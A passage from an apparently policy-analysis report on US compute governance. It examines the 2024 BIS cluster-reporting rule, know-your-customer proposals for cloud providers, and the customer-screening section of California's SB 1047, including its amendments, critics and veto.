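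The Commerce Department's *Commerce Marks One-Year Anniversary of Historic Biden-Harris Administration Executive Order on AI* (2024) stated that developers had notified the department of their test results, their training plans and the "large computing clusters they possess". It gave no number of companies or clusters, and no official count of responses appears to be public. BIS's figure of zero to 15 companies is an estimate of how many were above the thresholds and doesn't show how many reported.

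It is also unclear which clusters the companies reported, since no site in Epoch AI's record had yet reached the threshold at dense 16-bit precision. The companies may have counted 8-bit operations or included sparsity. They may also have reported clusters that were unfinished or below the threshold.

### The rule BIS proposed in September 2024

In the pilot, companies had to answer only one round of questions. On 9 September 2024, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced a proposed rule that would have required companies to report every quarter without being asked. In the bureau's *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), Under Secretary Alan Estevez described the rule as a continuation of its long history of defence industry surveys.

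The rule would have applied to US citizens and permanent residents, to organisations formed under US law, including their foreign branches, and to any individual in the United States. It depended on who owned the cluster rather than where it was, so an American company would have had to report a cluster it bought in Norway. A foreign company that owned a cluster in Texas directly, with no US subsidiary, seems to fall outside the rule, although the wording of the order itself was broad enough to include it.

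The procedure, according to the Federal Register notice, had five steps:

1. The owner emails BIS by 15 January, 15 April, 15 July or 15 October if it is acquiring, developing or coming into possession of a cluster above the threshold, or plans to do so within six months.
2. BIS replies with questions, which the owner must answer within 30 calendar days.
3. If the notice or the answers are incomplete, BIS asks for a corrected version within 14 days, and keeps asking until the submission is complete.
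4. If BIS needs an answer clarified, the owner has seven days to respond but may ask for more time.
5. Once the owner has nothing further to report, it confirms this by email every quarter. After seven confirmations in a row, it can stop until it has new activity.

If the rule had been in force, a company planning to acquire a finished cluster on 1 September 2025 would have had to report it in the notice due on 15 April, which covered everything planned up to 15 October. BIS would have learned of the purchase four and a half months in advance. If BIS had sent its questions on 1 May, the answers would have been due on 31 May. After a last notice of activity in October, the company would have sent its seven confirmations between January 2026 and July 2027. A company building its own cluster would have had to give notice earlier, because developing a cluster also had to be reported.

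Companies that had answered the pilot survey would have had to report only changes. The rule's wording left a gap for owners that BIS had never surveyed. The order covered anyone who possessed a large cluster, but the rule covered "coming into possession" of one. Read literally, an owner whose cluster was already running when the rule took effect, and who did not add to it, had no activity to report. The rule's introduction included companies that had already developed large clusters, which suggests that BIS did not intend this gap.

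The questions themselves fitted cluster owners badly. The rule listed four topics that BIS had to ask about:

- the training of dual-use foundation models, and its protection;
- the ownership and protection of their weights;
- their red-team results; and
- other information on their safety and reliability, or on risks to national security.

The first three items on the list concern only models, and the fourth doesn't mention clusters either. The list omitted clusters' location and total computing power, though the order required owners to report both. BIS could add its own questions and presumably would have asked for this information. But a cloud provider that trained no models would still have received questions about training runs and weights it did not have.

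### Penalties and the burden on companies

Mayer Brown's *US Department of Commerce Issues Proposal to Require Reporting* (2024) warned clients that the proposed rule carried the penalties of the existing survey regulations. If a company fails to answer, BIS can issue a subpoena and the government can ask a federal court to enforce it. Anyone who willfully fails to comply faces a fine of up to $10,000, up to a year in prison, or both. The fine would be negligible for the owner of a cluster like Colossus, which has an estimated $7 billion of hardware, so compliance would have depended on the threat of prison or a court order.

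These penalties apply to a person who receives a survey or another request for information and does not answer it properly. They might not have applied to an owner who never sent the first notice, because that owner would have received no request and could have argued that the criminal penalty did not apply. BIS did not propose to change that part of the regulations. The regulations also let BIS excuse a company from answering if it has been in business for less than a year, so a company newly formed to own a single data centre could have asked for an exemption.

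BIS estimated that the reports would take 5,000 hours a year across all companies. If 15 companies reported, each would spend about 330 hours, or roughly eight weeks of one person's work. BIS expected all of them to be "well-resourced technology companies" and certified that the rule would have no significant effect on small businesses. It also expected the number of companies to grow, though the department could limit this by updating the thresholds.

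Mayer Brown expected the reports to show the government where further licensing controls on AI might be justified, so a company's own report could have helped justify regulating it further.

### Comments on the proposal

BIS took comments until 11 October 2024 and asked in particular about the quarterly schedule, data storage and the thresholds. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2024), the country's main business lobby, found quarterly reports insufficiently justified and recommended annual ones. Annual reports would have given BIS less information about clusters, which can grow quickly. Colossus, for example, doubled in size in under six months. If BIS had also kept the six-month look-ahead, an annual notice would have covered plans for only half of the coming year, and BIS might have learned of the rest after the machines were running.

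In *Response to BIS AI Reporting Requirements RFC* (2024), MIRI, a research institute concerned with the dangers of advanced AI, supported the reports. It suggested matching their frequency to the typical length of a large training run, with extra reports after significant unexpected events. A schedule based on training runs suits models better than clusters, because a cluster's capacity changes when its owner installs chips, however long its jobs run. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for stricter AI rules, called quarterly reporting a good first step but thought these snapshots had limited use without more context.

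BIS reasonably asked how the reported information should be stored. It described the information as "extremely sensitive", and a competitor or a foreign government would want to know where a company planned to put its next 100,000 chips. Yet the rule had owners send their first notice to an ordinary email address.

### The revocation

President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, less than a year after BIS sent out the pilot survey. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) identifies the revoking order as Executive Order 14148. BIS had not finalized its proposed rule before the revocation and does not appear to have done so since. It is unclear whether BIS formally withdrew the proposal.

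The revocation of Executive Order 14110 removed the instruction to collect cluster reports but did not repeal the power to collect them. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had also cited the Defense Production Act and the 2012 executive order that delegated the act's survey power, and the revocation left both in place. BIS could have sent cluster owners another survey without a new law for as long as Congress kept that power in force. The answers from 2024 remain confidential under the act, so any list of clusters BIS compiled from them is still unpublished.

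## How customer screening for computing power was designed

Officials could use the cluster reports under Executive Order 14110 to find out where the large clusters were, but not who was renting them. Customer screening is meant to identify the renters. Its designers borrowed the idea from banking, and in January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a version for cloud companies. The proposal applied to foreign customers, regardless of the size of the cluster they used.

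### The banking model

*Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) starts from the duties of US banks under the Bank Secrecy Act. When a company opens an account, the bank records the identity of the company and its beneficial owners, the people who ultimately own or control it. The bank verifies those details and investigates riskier customers more closely. While the account is open, the bank watches for activity that does not fit what it knows about the customer. It reports anything suspicious to the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), a US Treasury unit that regulates banks and conducts investigations.

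These duties achieved little until regulators enforced them. From 1972 to 1985, banks seldom filed the reports the act required. Then regulators fined the Bank of Boston $500,000, and reporting rose sharply. Compliance is also expensive. Egan and Heim cite an estimate that US financial institutions spent $40.7 billion complying with financial crime rules in 2022.

Bank customers also adapted, by splitting deposits to stay below the reporting threshold. Banks must report cash transactions of more than $10,000 in a day, so a customer with $27,000 to hide might deposit $9,000 on each of three days. Lawyers call this "structuring", and Congress made it a crime in itself. Any rule with a published threshold encourages people to split their activity in the same way.

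### Egan and Heim's scheme

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to make cloud companies and other compute providers screen their largest AI customers, partly because export controls stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced US chips but not from renting them remotely. They opposed a complete ban on such rentals because a provider, unlike a chip exporter, can see how much computing power a customer uses and cut off access at any time.

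The threshold for customer screening measures the total number of operations a customer uses, though it is often grouped with triggers based on cluster capacity. Providers can estimate this total from customers' bills, since they charge by the chip-hour. A customer who rents 20,000 H100s for 30 days uses 14.4 million chip-hours, or at most 5.1 × 10^25 operations at dense 16-bit precision. If the threshold were 10^26 operations, that customer would reach it after about 58 days, using machines with only a fifth of the capacity that made a cluster reportable under the executive order.

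Egan and Heim suggested setting the initial threshold at the amount of computing used to train models such as GPT-4, which by one estimate cost $50 million to train. The government would review the threshold regularly. Providers would set warnings at points such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. In this example, the warnings would come on about days 29 and 47. A customer who reached the threshold without passing the checks would lose access.

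A customer's total computing use is an imperfect guide to the size of its models. Egan and Heim note that developers run many experiments, so a project may use two to four times as many operations as the final training run. A customer could therefore cross the threshold without training any single model of that size. Egan and Heim expected few borderline cases, because most customers use far less or far more computing power than the threshold.

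Above the threshold, a provider would have to:

- collect the company's registration details and the names of its directors, board members and beneficial owners;
- check this information against government registers;
- ask what the computing power is for, and who else will use it if the customer plans to sublet it;
- watch for changes, such as a contract that grows well beyond the stated project; and
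- keep records of whom it served and whom it refused.

The provider would also compare each customer with "high-risk" profiles written by the government and report any match. Some of the suggested criteria are easy to check, such as whether the customer is on a US sanctions list or the Entity List of organisations that face export restrictions. Others require judgement, such as whether the customer's funding is unclear, its board has close ties to a country of concern, or it has requested much more computing power than leading models normally need.

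Egan and Heim proposed a new unit in the Commerce Department to interpret the reports, drawing on FinCEN's experience and on technical experts from outside government. Under their proposal, the government could order a provider to pause or stop serving a customer, reward employees who reported violations, and make its own spot checks. Spot checks would be practical because so few customers would be above the threshold.

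Structuring would mainly involve opening several accounts with one provider under different names, or spreading work among several providers so that none saw the total. Providers already look for the first kind when they enforce their terms of service. Detecting the second would require competitors to compare customers, which US antitrust law may restrict. Egan and Heim point out that antitrust officials had already accepted similar sharing of information about cyber threats. They also suggest private set intersection, a cryptographic method that lets two companies find their shared customers without revealing the rest of their lists.

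A customer can split cash among banks to stay below a reporting threshold without losing value, because $9,000 is worth the same at any bank. Splitting computing power across clusters has a drawback, since chips with slow connections between them train a large model poorly. How far developers can still get by splitting a training run this way is a separate technical question.

### What a provider can learn about a customer's work

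Heim and colleagues proposed a broader role for compute providers as intermediaries between governments and AI developers. Providers would protect models and data from theft, keep records of who used how much computing power, verify what customers told them, and enforce rules by restricting access.

In one example of verification, a developer says it is training several small models and therefore has nothing to report. The provider would compare this claim with the developer's usage and tell regulators if the two did not match. Before giving a developer access to the machines for a large training run, a provider could also ask for proof that the developer had notified the government of the run.

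Customer screening depends on what a provider can observe. Cloud companies promise their customers confidentiality, and some sell "confidential computing", which uses special hardware to prevent even the provider from reading a customer's data. But a provider still knows which chips the customer is using, how they are networked, and how long they run. The table summarises Heim and colleagues' assessment of what providers could do with this information.

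| Question about a customer | Can the provider answer it without reading code or data? |
|---|---|
| Who is the customer? | Probably, if the checks are rigorous |
| Is a very large job training a model or running a finished one? | Probably |
| How many operations did the job use? | Yes, approximately |
| What data did the customer train on? | No |
| Did the customer run a particular safety test? | No |
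| Which model is the customer running? | No |

The fourth row would have mattered under the executive order, which set the reporting threshold a thousand times lower for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. A provider could see that a job had used 10^24 operations, but not whether the data was DNA or English text, so it could not tell whether the developer had to report the model.

Heim and colleagues suggest that confidential computing might eventually let a customer prove a specific fact about its work, such as what kind of data it used, without showing the provider anything else. They say this needs further research. They also acknowledge that a customer might disguise one kind of job as another, and that methods for classifying jobs would have to withstand this.

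Enforcement has the same limits. A provider can easily close a customer's account, but it cannot block only a dangerous model unless it can tell that model apart from the customer's other work.

### The federal proposal of January 2024

The federal proposal was originally meant to stop foreign hackers from renting American servers, attacking American targets from them, and moving to new servers before investigators could track them. On 19 January 2021, the day before his first term ended, President Trump signed Executive Order 13984, ordering the Commerce Department to propose rules that would require US providers of infrastructure as a service (IaaS) to verify their foreign customers' identities. The department asked for public comments that September and received 21.

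President Biden's 2023 order also told the department to propose requiring US providers to report foreign customers who trained certain large AI models, and to make their foreign resellers verify customers too. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024), a proposed rule published on 29 January, covered all of these instructions.

The proposal required every US provider to have a written customer identification programme. Mayer Brown (2024) compared these programmes to the ones banks have had for years. A provider would collect each customer's name, address, email address, telephone number, source of payment and the internet addresses used to reach the account. It would use these to decide whether the customer was foreign. If so, it would have to verify the identity of the customer and of any foreign individual who owned at least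 25% of the customer or had substantial control over it.

Providers could choose their own methods as long as they could form a "reasonable belief" about who the customer was. They would have to decide in advance what to do when verification failed, such as refusing to open the account or watching it more closely. They would also have to keep the records for two years after the customer last used or closed the account, and certify to the department every year that the programme was up to date.

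Under the existing system, hackers could rent American servers through foreign resellers that never asked who they were. Under the proposal, a US provider could deal only with foreign resellers that had identification programmes of the same standard. If the provider received evidence that a reseller was not following its programme, it would have to end the relationship within 30 days.

Under a separate duty, a provider would have 15 days to report a deal that could result in a foreign person training a large AI model capable of helping with cyberattacks. The proposal counted deliberate avoidance of the facts as knowledge, so a provider that avoided them would still have to report. The report would identify the customer and give the expected start and end dates of the training, the estimated number of operations, the type of chip, and the customer's measures for protecting the model. It would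 also list any thefts of the customer's model weights or source code in the previous four years.

The proposal's examples show how widely this duty reached. In one, an American company invests in a foreign AI developer and pays partly in credits for its own cloud service. If the investor has reason to believe that the developer will use the credits to train such a model, it has to report the deal. In another, an American company trains a model for a foreign client on machines housed in someone else's building. The company has to report the training, but the building's owner does not.

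The penalties for violating the screening rules were much heavier than those for failing to report a cluster. The proposal relied on the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which gives the president powers over foreign dealings during a declared emergency. A civil penalty could reach twice the value of the deal, so a provider that failed to report a $50 million training contract could owe $100 million. Willful violations carried a fine of up to $1 million and a prison sentence of up to 20 years.

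### Why cluster size hardly mattered

The identity checks depended on the customer's nationality, and the AI reports depended on nationality and the model.

| Customer of a US provider | Must the provider verify its identity? | Must the provider report its AI training? |
|---|---|---|
| American-owned company renting 150,000 H100s to train a very large model | No | No |
| French company renting one small server for its website | Yes | No |
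| French company training a model that meets the department's technical conditions | Yes | Yes |

The first customer would be using one of the largest clusters in the world. The provider would have had to report the cluster under the separate rules for cluster owners, but officials would have learned nothing about the customer under the IaaS proposal. SB 1047, by contrast, based screening on the customer's access to a large cluster.

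Cluster size never triggered identity checks, but it could help determine which models were reportable. The Commerce Department planned to publish the technical conditions for a reportable model later, and suggested that they might include the amount of computing used in training. Until then, the order's interim definition applied, including its 10^20 cluster condition.

In 2023, Egan and Heim had recommended building on the 2021 order with light checks for all cloud customers and thorough ones above the threshold. The department instead proposed light checks for foreigners only. Heim and colleagues wanted to extend the duties to domestic customers whose computing use reached the level of the most advanced AI, because an American developer can also build a dangerous model.

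### Objections and replies

The proposal's breadth drew criticism from the start. The law firm Wilson Sonsini warned in *First Proposed Rules Under Biden AI Order Issued* that the proposal would apply to smaller companies and that its definition could cover any sufficiently large AI model. The department estimated that between 25 and 1,837 firms would have to comply. The higher figure includes every US telecommunications reseller, most of which probably do not sell IaaS.

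The department expected modest costs, with 80 hours of a manager's time to develop a programme and about 20 minutes, or $39, to verify each new account. But it assumed no firm would have more than 1,000 new accounts a year, which seems very low for the largest cloud companies.

Voci (2024), writing for the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, argued that the checks would not stop hackers, because they lie about their names, hide their locations and steal the login details of real American customers, whom providers would not need to verify. Some commenters had made a similar point in 2021. The objection is strong for people who rent a single server for an afternoon, but weaker for AI developers. Egan and Heim point out that a customer who wants thousands of chips usually has to negotiate with the provider's sales staff, and a false identity is much harder to maintain through a contract worth tens of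 millions of dollars.

Voci also rejected the comparison with banks because banks around the world follow common standards for identifying customers, while foreign cloud companies generally do not verify identities. Customers who disliked the American rules could therefore move to a foreign competitor. Egan and Heim shared this concern and wanted an international body for computing power, modelled on the one that sets standards against money laundering. Their proposal depends on other governments agreeing to join.

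Privacy was another concern. Voci warned that European regulators already distrusted American cloud companies' handling of personal data, and that a new duty to collect it for the US government would increase that distrust. The department had considered European and Californian privacy law after the 2021 comments. It replied that the information was either unprotected or covered by exemptions, and it dropped the idea of collecting national identification numbers because that would be unduly burdensome. Heim and colleagues argue instead that privacy laws mainly protect individuals, while the customers who train the largest models are companies. That argument suits a scheme with a high threshold, but the proposal would also have covered individuals, such as a German student renting one server.

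The AI reports raised a separate legal problem. According to Voci, the Stored Communications Act forbids cloud companies to disclose customer records unless they have legal process or the customer's consent, or one of a few narrow exceptions applies. Voci added that providers have no direct access to some of the information the reports required, such as a customer's training and cybersecurity practices. This agrees with Heim and colleagues' account of what providers can see. A provider could ask the customer but would have little way to check the answer.

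The Chamber suggested a narrower duty, under which providers would report a foreign customer only if it used a set amount of computing, such as 10^26 operations, on export-controlled chips within a limited period, such as three months. Voci argued that these are the only criteria a provider can normally observe. Without the time limit, the rule would eventually catch customers who used computing power steadily for years for other purposes.

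A threshold for total operations within a time limit also, in effect, sets a minimum capacity. To perform 10^26 operations in 90 days, a customer needs an average of about 1.3 × 10^19 operations per second, or 13,000 H100s running at their full dense 16-bit speed. The cloud industry's alternative was therefore closer to a capacity trigger than the government's proposal was, although it measured one customer's use, not a cluster's capacity.

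### What became of the proposal

The comment period closed on 29 April 2024, and the department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office. The revocation of Executive Order 14110 then removed the instructions to require the AI reports and to impose the duties concerning foreign resellers.

It did not remove the 2021 order, which President Trump had signed. That order builds on a national emergency over cyberattacks declared in 2015 under Executive Order 13694. President Trump amended the 2015 order in June 2025 but did not revoke it, according to Jenner & Block's *White House Narrows and Refocuses Biden Executive Order on Strengthening Federal Cybersecurity*. The Commerce Department therefore seems to still have a legal basis for the identity checks, though it would need new authority for the AI reports.

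The Department of Commerce does not appear to have used that basis. AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, based on a March 2025 copy of the document, lists the rule as proposed, not enacted. The department does not appear to have issued a final version by December 2026, and it is unclear whether it has formally withdrawn the proposal. The November 2026 export rule addresses foreign customers' remote use of American chips, but does so by requiring licences for the chips.

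## How SB 1047 would have made cluster operators screen customers

Senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047 in California nine days after the Commerce Department published its cloud proposal. The bill mainly concerned developers of very large models, but section 22604 would have made companies that rent out large clusters screen some of their customers. Unlike the federal proposal, it covered both American and foreign customers. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis of the bill, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), Wiener wanted cloud companies to help keep "malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries" from misusing AI.

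### The two-step trigger

Under the final text, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), two conditions must hold before anyone has to screen a customer. The provider must operate a cluster with a capacity of at least 10^20 OP/s, and the customer must use enough computing power to train a "covered model". There are two kinds of covered model:

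- a model whose training takes more than 10^26 operations and costs more than $100 million; and
- a model that a developer makes by fine-tuning a covered model, using at least 3 × 10^25 operations at a cost of more than $10 million.

Both costs use the average market price of cloud computing when the work starts.

If an H100 rents for $2.50 an hour and training achieves 40% utilisation, reaching 10^26 operations takes about 70 million chip-hours and costs about $175 million. The table applies the two conditions under these assumptions.

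| Provider's cluster | Customer | Must the provider screen? |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 H100s | Rents 50,000 for 60 days | Yes |
| 120,000 H100s | Rents 500 for 60 days | No, because the customer uses too little |
| 60,000 H100s | Rents all of them for 60 days | No at 16-bit precision, because the cluster is too small |
| 120,000 H100s | None, since the provider trains its own model | No, because there is no customer |

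The bill gives no formula for how much computing power is enough. An operator could assume that the chips run at full theoretical speed, in which case 10^26 operations would take only 28 million chip-hours and cost $70 million. Screening would then start at 40 million chip-hours, when the cost reaches the required $100 million, instead of at 70 million.

Fine-tuning could lower the screening level further. The bill counts a company that fine-tunes a covered model using 3 × 10^25 operations as the developer of a new covered model. At 40% utilisation, that takes about 21 million chip-hours and costs about $53 million, so a cautious operator would start screening customers at that level. However, only a customer that already had a covered model could use the chips this way.

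SB 1047 also set no time limit, so it is unclear whether an operator would have had to screen a customer that rented 2,000 H100s continuously for four years, using 70 million chip-hours. A three-month limit, which the U.S. Chamber of Commerce suggested for the federal rule, would have settled this.

From 2027, California's Government Operations Agency would have set the number of operations that makes a model a covered model, and updated it every year. Each update would have changed which customers an operator had to screen. The agency would have had no power to change the 10^20 OP/s threshold for clusters, so only the legislature could have raised it as chips improved.

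### What the operator would have to do

An operator would have needed written policies and procedures for each of its duties, beginning with obtaining the customer's identity and business purpose for using the cluster. On identification, the bill required less than the federal proposal. Section 22604 does not mention owners or directors, so a shell company could apparently have complied by giving its own name. It does not mention resellers either, so if a reseller had rented 50,000 chips and sublet them, the operator would have had to identify the reseller but not the companies using the chips.

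The operator would record how the customer pays and where the money comes from, including any bank, account number, credit card or cryptocurrency wallet. A payment from an unexpected source might point to an owner whom the customer had not named. The operator would also record the email address and telephone number it used to verify the customer's identity.

Next, the operator would have had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model. The bill set no standard for this assessment, such as the "reasonable belief" about identity that the federal proposal required, and attached no consequence to the answer. An operator that expected a customer to train a covered model would not have had to refuse the customer, tell the state, or check that the customer had met its own duties as a developer. The other checks would have applied even to a customer that answered "no", because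 they depended on how much computing power the customer used.

If a customer repeatedly uses that much computing power, the operator must validate the information it first collected and reassess the customer's intentions before each use. The bill uses "validate" only for repeat customers. For a first rental, the operator must "obtain" the information, and the only sign that it must check anything is a reference to contact details used for verification.

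Once the customer has access, the operator must keep a record of the IP addresses the customer uses to access or administer the machines, along with the date and time of each access or administrative action. These logs could show that an account supposedly run from San Francisco was run from somewhere else, although a customer could hide its location by connecting through another computer.

Operators would have had to keep "appropriate records" of what they did under section 22604, including their policies and procedures, for seven years, compared with only two under the federal proposal. California's attorney general could have requested the records at any time, but operators would not have had to send regular reports.

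The records would have been most useful for finding developers that ignored the bill. Before training a covered model, a developer would have had to publish a safety plan and send a copy to the attorney general. If officials suspected that a company had trained such a model without doing so, they could have asked cloud providers what the company had told them. Officials would have needed a reason to ask, though, since no operator would have had to volunteer the information.

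Finally, the bill required operators to be able to promptly shut down any resources used to train or run models under the customer's control. This covered all such models, including small ones and ones already serving the public. The bill did not specify when operators should use this ability or who could order them to. Developers needed a similar ability, but they also had to describe in advance when they would use it and consider whether a shutdown might disrupt critical infrastructure. Operators had neither duty, although a cloud provider might know much less than the developer about who depended on a model.

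### One customer, two rentals

In March, Quillfern, an invented start-up, asks to rent 50,000 of a cloud provider's 120,000 H100s for 60 days. At $2.50 per chip-hour, the price is $180 million. The provider's sales staff calculate that the chips could perform about 1.03 × 10^26 operations at 40% utilisation, just above the threshold for a covered model.

The provider questions Quillfern now, even though the duties strictly begin when a customer "utilizes" the computing power and Quillfern has not used any yet. The provider has to question a "prospective customer", which makes sense only before the rental starts.

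Quillfern gives its registered name, a company email address and telephone number, and its bank account details. The provider can look the company up in a public register, call the number, and check whether the deposit comes from that account. Quillfern also says it is building software to draft contracts, but the provider has to take its word for this.

When the provider asks about covered models, Quillfern says it will train four separate models with about 2.5 × 10^25 operations each, too few for any of them to be covered. The provider cannot check this claim in advance, because 50,000 chips can train one large model or four smaller ones. It records the answer and its assessment that Quillfern does not intend to train a covered model, then signs the contract.

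The rental runs through June and July. The provider keeps the access logs and has its shutdown procedure ready. Its engineers might notice that all 50,000 chips are running a single job, but section 22604 does not require them to look, or to act on what they see, during the rental.

In November, Quillfern asks for 80,000 chips for another 60 days. The provider must validate the company's details and assess its intentions again before the rental starts. If the provider's own usage records from earlier show one job of 10^26 operations, it can ask why Quillfern didn't train the four smaller models. Quillfern might reply that its plans changed, and the provider could still rent it the chips.

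The provider would have had to check again only if Quillfern began a second use. If Quillfern had extended its first contract in July and kept the machines running, the provider could have argued that this was one continuous use and required no second check.

### Penalties for operators

The attorney general could have sued an operator for up to $50,000 for a first violation of section 22604 and up to $100,000 for each later one, with a limit of $10 million for related violations, which an operator would reach after about 100 of them. In the Quillfern example, if a court treated skipping every check on the first rental as one violation, the maximum fine would be less than 0.03% of the contract's price.

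The fines were therefore too small to deter a large cloud company alone. The attorney general could also have sought a compliance order, damages and legal costs, and a lawsuit over a dangerous customer would have embarrassed any provider. But an operator that expected nobody to check would have had little financial reason to question a customer worth $180 million.

Larger penalties would have applied when a violation caused death, injury, theft or harm to property, or posed an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum was 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the covered model, or 30% for later violations. The clause did not limit these penalties to developers, so the attorney general might have tried to use it against an operator whose careless screening had contributed to a disaster. The operator could have replied that the bill set separate fines for operators. The *SB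 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*, which defends the bill, supports that reading by listing cloud providers under the $50,000 fines and reserving the harm-based penalties for "all other violations".

### How the section changed between drafts

The California Legislature amended the bill ten times between 20 March and 22 August 2024. The table compares the original bill, the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), with the 3 July version and the final text.

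| | 7 February | 3 July | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intention to assess | To "deploy" a covered model | To "train" one | To "train" one |
| Repeat checks | Every year | Before each further use | Before each further use |
| Shutdown ability | "in the event of an emergency" | For any resources that train or run the customer's models | Same as July |
| Who can request records | Attorney general or a new Frontier Model Division | Same as February | Attorney general |
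| Corporate contact details in place of an individual's | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Allowed |
| Public price list | Required | Required | Not required |
| Highest fine for a first violation | 10% of the model's development cost, excluding labour | 10% of the cost of the computing power for training | $50,000 |

The change from "deploy" to "train" corrected a mismatch. The original bill required an operator to act when a customer used enough computing power to *train* a covered model. But the operator then had to ask whether the customer meant to *deploy* one, which usually means making it available to users. A developer that planned to train a model on the rented cluster and serve it from other machines could truthfully have answered "no".

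The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection introduced the new wording in June in its analysis, *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024), which includes a marked-up copy of the bill. The committee did not explain the new wording, which it added along with many other edits meant to clarify the language. Some of the bill's defenders missed the change. Their section-by-section summary covers the August text but still describes operators asking about plans to deploy.

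The drawback of the correction was that a customer could rent a large cluster only to run a covered model, perhaps a stolen one, and truthfully say that it did not intend to train anything. The operator would still have to identify the customer and be able to shut it down, but it would no longer have to ask whether the customer planned to run such a model.

The same committee replaced yearly checks with a check before each further use. A customer that returned three times in a year would face more checks than before, while one that kept the same machines for three years might face none after the first.

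The new definition of a developer also closed a gap between operators and developers. The original definition excluded "a computing cluster", and the committee asked whether OpenAI could buy a cluster, use it only to train its next model, and claim that it was not a developer. The new definition depended on who trained the model, so a company that trained a model on its own cluster would still have had a developer's duties, even if it had no customers to screen.

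Another early provision, section 22605, would have required cluster operators to publish a uniform price list and avoid unlawful discrimination or anti-competitive conduct in setting prices and granting access. By April, Wiener had added an exception allowing free or cheaper access for public bodies, universities and non-commercial researchers. Developers that sold access to covered models would have had a similar duty to publish prices.

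Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's three sponsors, argued that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled both cloud computing and large models, and could favour some customers over competitors. It argued that start-ups without a large backer would then pay more for the same machines. The pricing duty had little to do with catastrophic risks from AI. It would probably have changed the operators' business more than screening, because the price list would have applied to everyone who rented time on the cluster and not just the very largest customers. The legislature removed the duty in August, and the final text skips from section 22604 to section 22606.

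The August amendments also replaced the percentage-based fines on operators with fixed ones. Under the July version, a provider that failed to screen Quillfern could have owed up to $18 million if Quillfern trained a covered model. But if Quillfern had trained only smaller models, there would have been no covered model on which to base the percentage. Fixed fines solved that problem and cut the maximum for a first violation to a tiny fraction of what it had been.

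### Objections and replies

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (2024), a civil liberties group, objected to section 22604 in a letter to the Senate Judiciary Committee on 26 March. Hayley Tsukayama, who signed the letter, wrote that operators would have to collect personal information, keep it for seven years and give records to the state on request. The bill did not make clear how the attorney general, the planned Frontier Model Division or other law enforcement agencies could demand this information or a shutdown. Tsukayama warned that this could lead to "troublesome government control" over models with legal uses. The group offered to support the bill if the legislature narrowed it to CalCompute, a planned public computing cluster.

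The final text partly met this objection by removing the Frontier Model Division and letting an operator ask a company for corporate contact details instead of information about a particular employee. Nearly all the customers would have been companies anyway, since few individuals can spend $100 million on computing power. But the June amendments strengthened the concern about shutdowns, because they removed the reference to an emergency without adding another condition.

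The two sides also read the duty to hand over records differently. According to the section-by-section summary, an operator would have to show the attorney general records of what it had done but not "the customer records themselves". The bill's phrase "records of actions taken" can reasonably be read that way, but the bill contains no exception for customer records. A note that an operator checked a customer's bank account on 3 March is a record of an action, and it is hard to see how it would be useful without the customer's name.

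This disagreement affects whether the section would have conflicted with federal communications law. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected to the federal cloud proposal under the Stored Communications Act. The same objection would apply to SB 1047 if the records included customer information, because California's attorney general could have obtained them without legal process or the customer's consent. The bill did not apply where federal law preempted it, so an operator could have refused the attorney general's request until it received a court order, or written the customer's consent into the contract.

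Opponents also complained about cost, though mostly about the bill as a whole. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce told the Assembly committee that the bill's requirements were vague and impractical and would create high compliance costs. The coalition did not single out customer screening in the passages the committee quoted. The committee answered that the requirements were "not onerous", and Wiener said they would affect only a handful of companies training the most expensive models.

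Anthropic (2024), which both develops large models and rents computing power, asked the legislature in July to amend the bill. A month later, it listed the screening rules among several concerns that the amendments had not addressed, but thought the resulting burdens would probably be manageable if the state applied the rules sensibly.

The cost of screening seems small. An operator would have to question only customers spending tens or hundreds of millions of dollars, and it would already know their names, contact details and banks from negotiating the contracts. The extra work would be in keeping the records, repeating the checks and building a reliable way to shut down one customer's computing without disturbing the others.

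Critics also objected more broadly that the bill would drive business out of California. The trade associations said it would make AI "too risky in California", and the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz (2024) wrote to Wiener that it would hinder innovation and investment. With the screening rules, the worry is that customers would rent from providers elsewhere.

A customer would have gained little by switching providers. Section 22604 did not require the cluster to be in California, so a provider with offices in the state might not have avoided the rules by putting its machines in Texas. It is less certain how far California could have enforced the rules against a provider with no connection to the state. A developer's own duties did not depend on whose machines it rented, so switching would have spared it only a few questions and some record-keeping. The pricing duty might have given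 providers a stronger reason to leave, but the legislature had already removed it.

### The governor's veto

Both houses passed the final text at the end of August, and Governor Newsom vetoed it on 29 September. Newsom mentioned cluster operators only once in his veto message, when he summarised the bill as covering large developers and the companies that provide their computing power. He did not mention customer screening, its cost to cloud providers or its effect on their customers' privacy.

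Newsom objected to how the bill regulated models. He argued that a law limited to the largest and most expensive ones could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether the setting was high-risk or the data sensitive. He agreed with Wiener that California should not wait for a catastrophe to act, and accepted that the state might need its own rules if Congress did nothing. But he wanted those rules to be based on evidence about what AI systems can do.

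The argument about smaller models also applies to section 22604, which used the definition of a covered model to decide which customers an operator had to screen. A customer training a small but dangerous biological model would have gone unscreened, even on the largest cluster in the state. The legislature could have fixed this by choosing a different level of use for screening. Newsom did not discuss this option, so the veto does not show whether he would have accepted a separate bill on customer screening. EPIC's *California Tech Legislation Roundup* describes Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which became law in 2025, as a "pared down version" of SB 1047.

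## What a cluster trigger catches and what it misses

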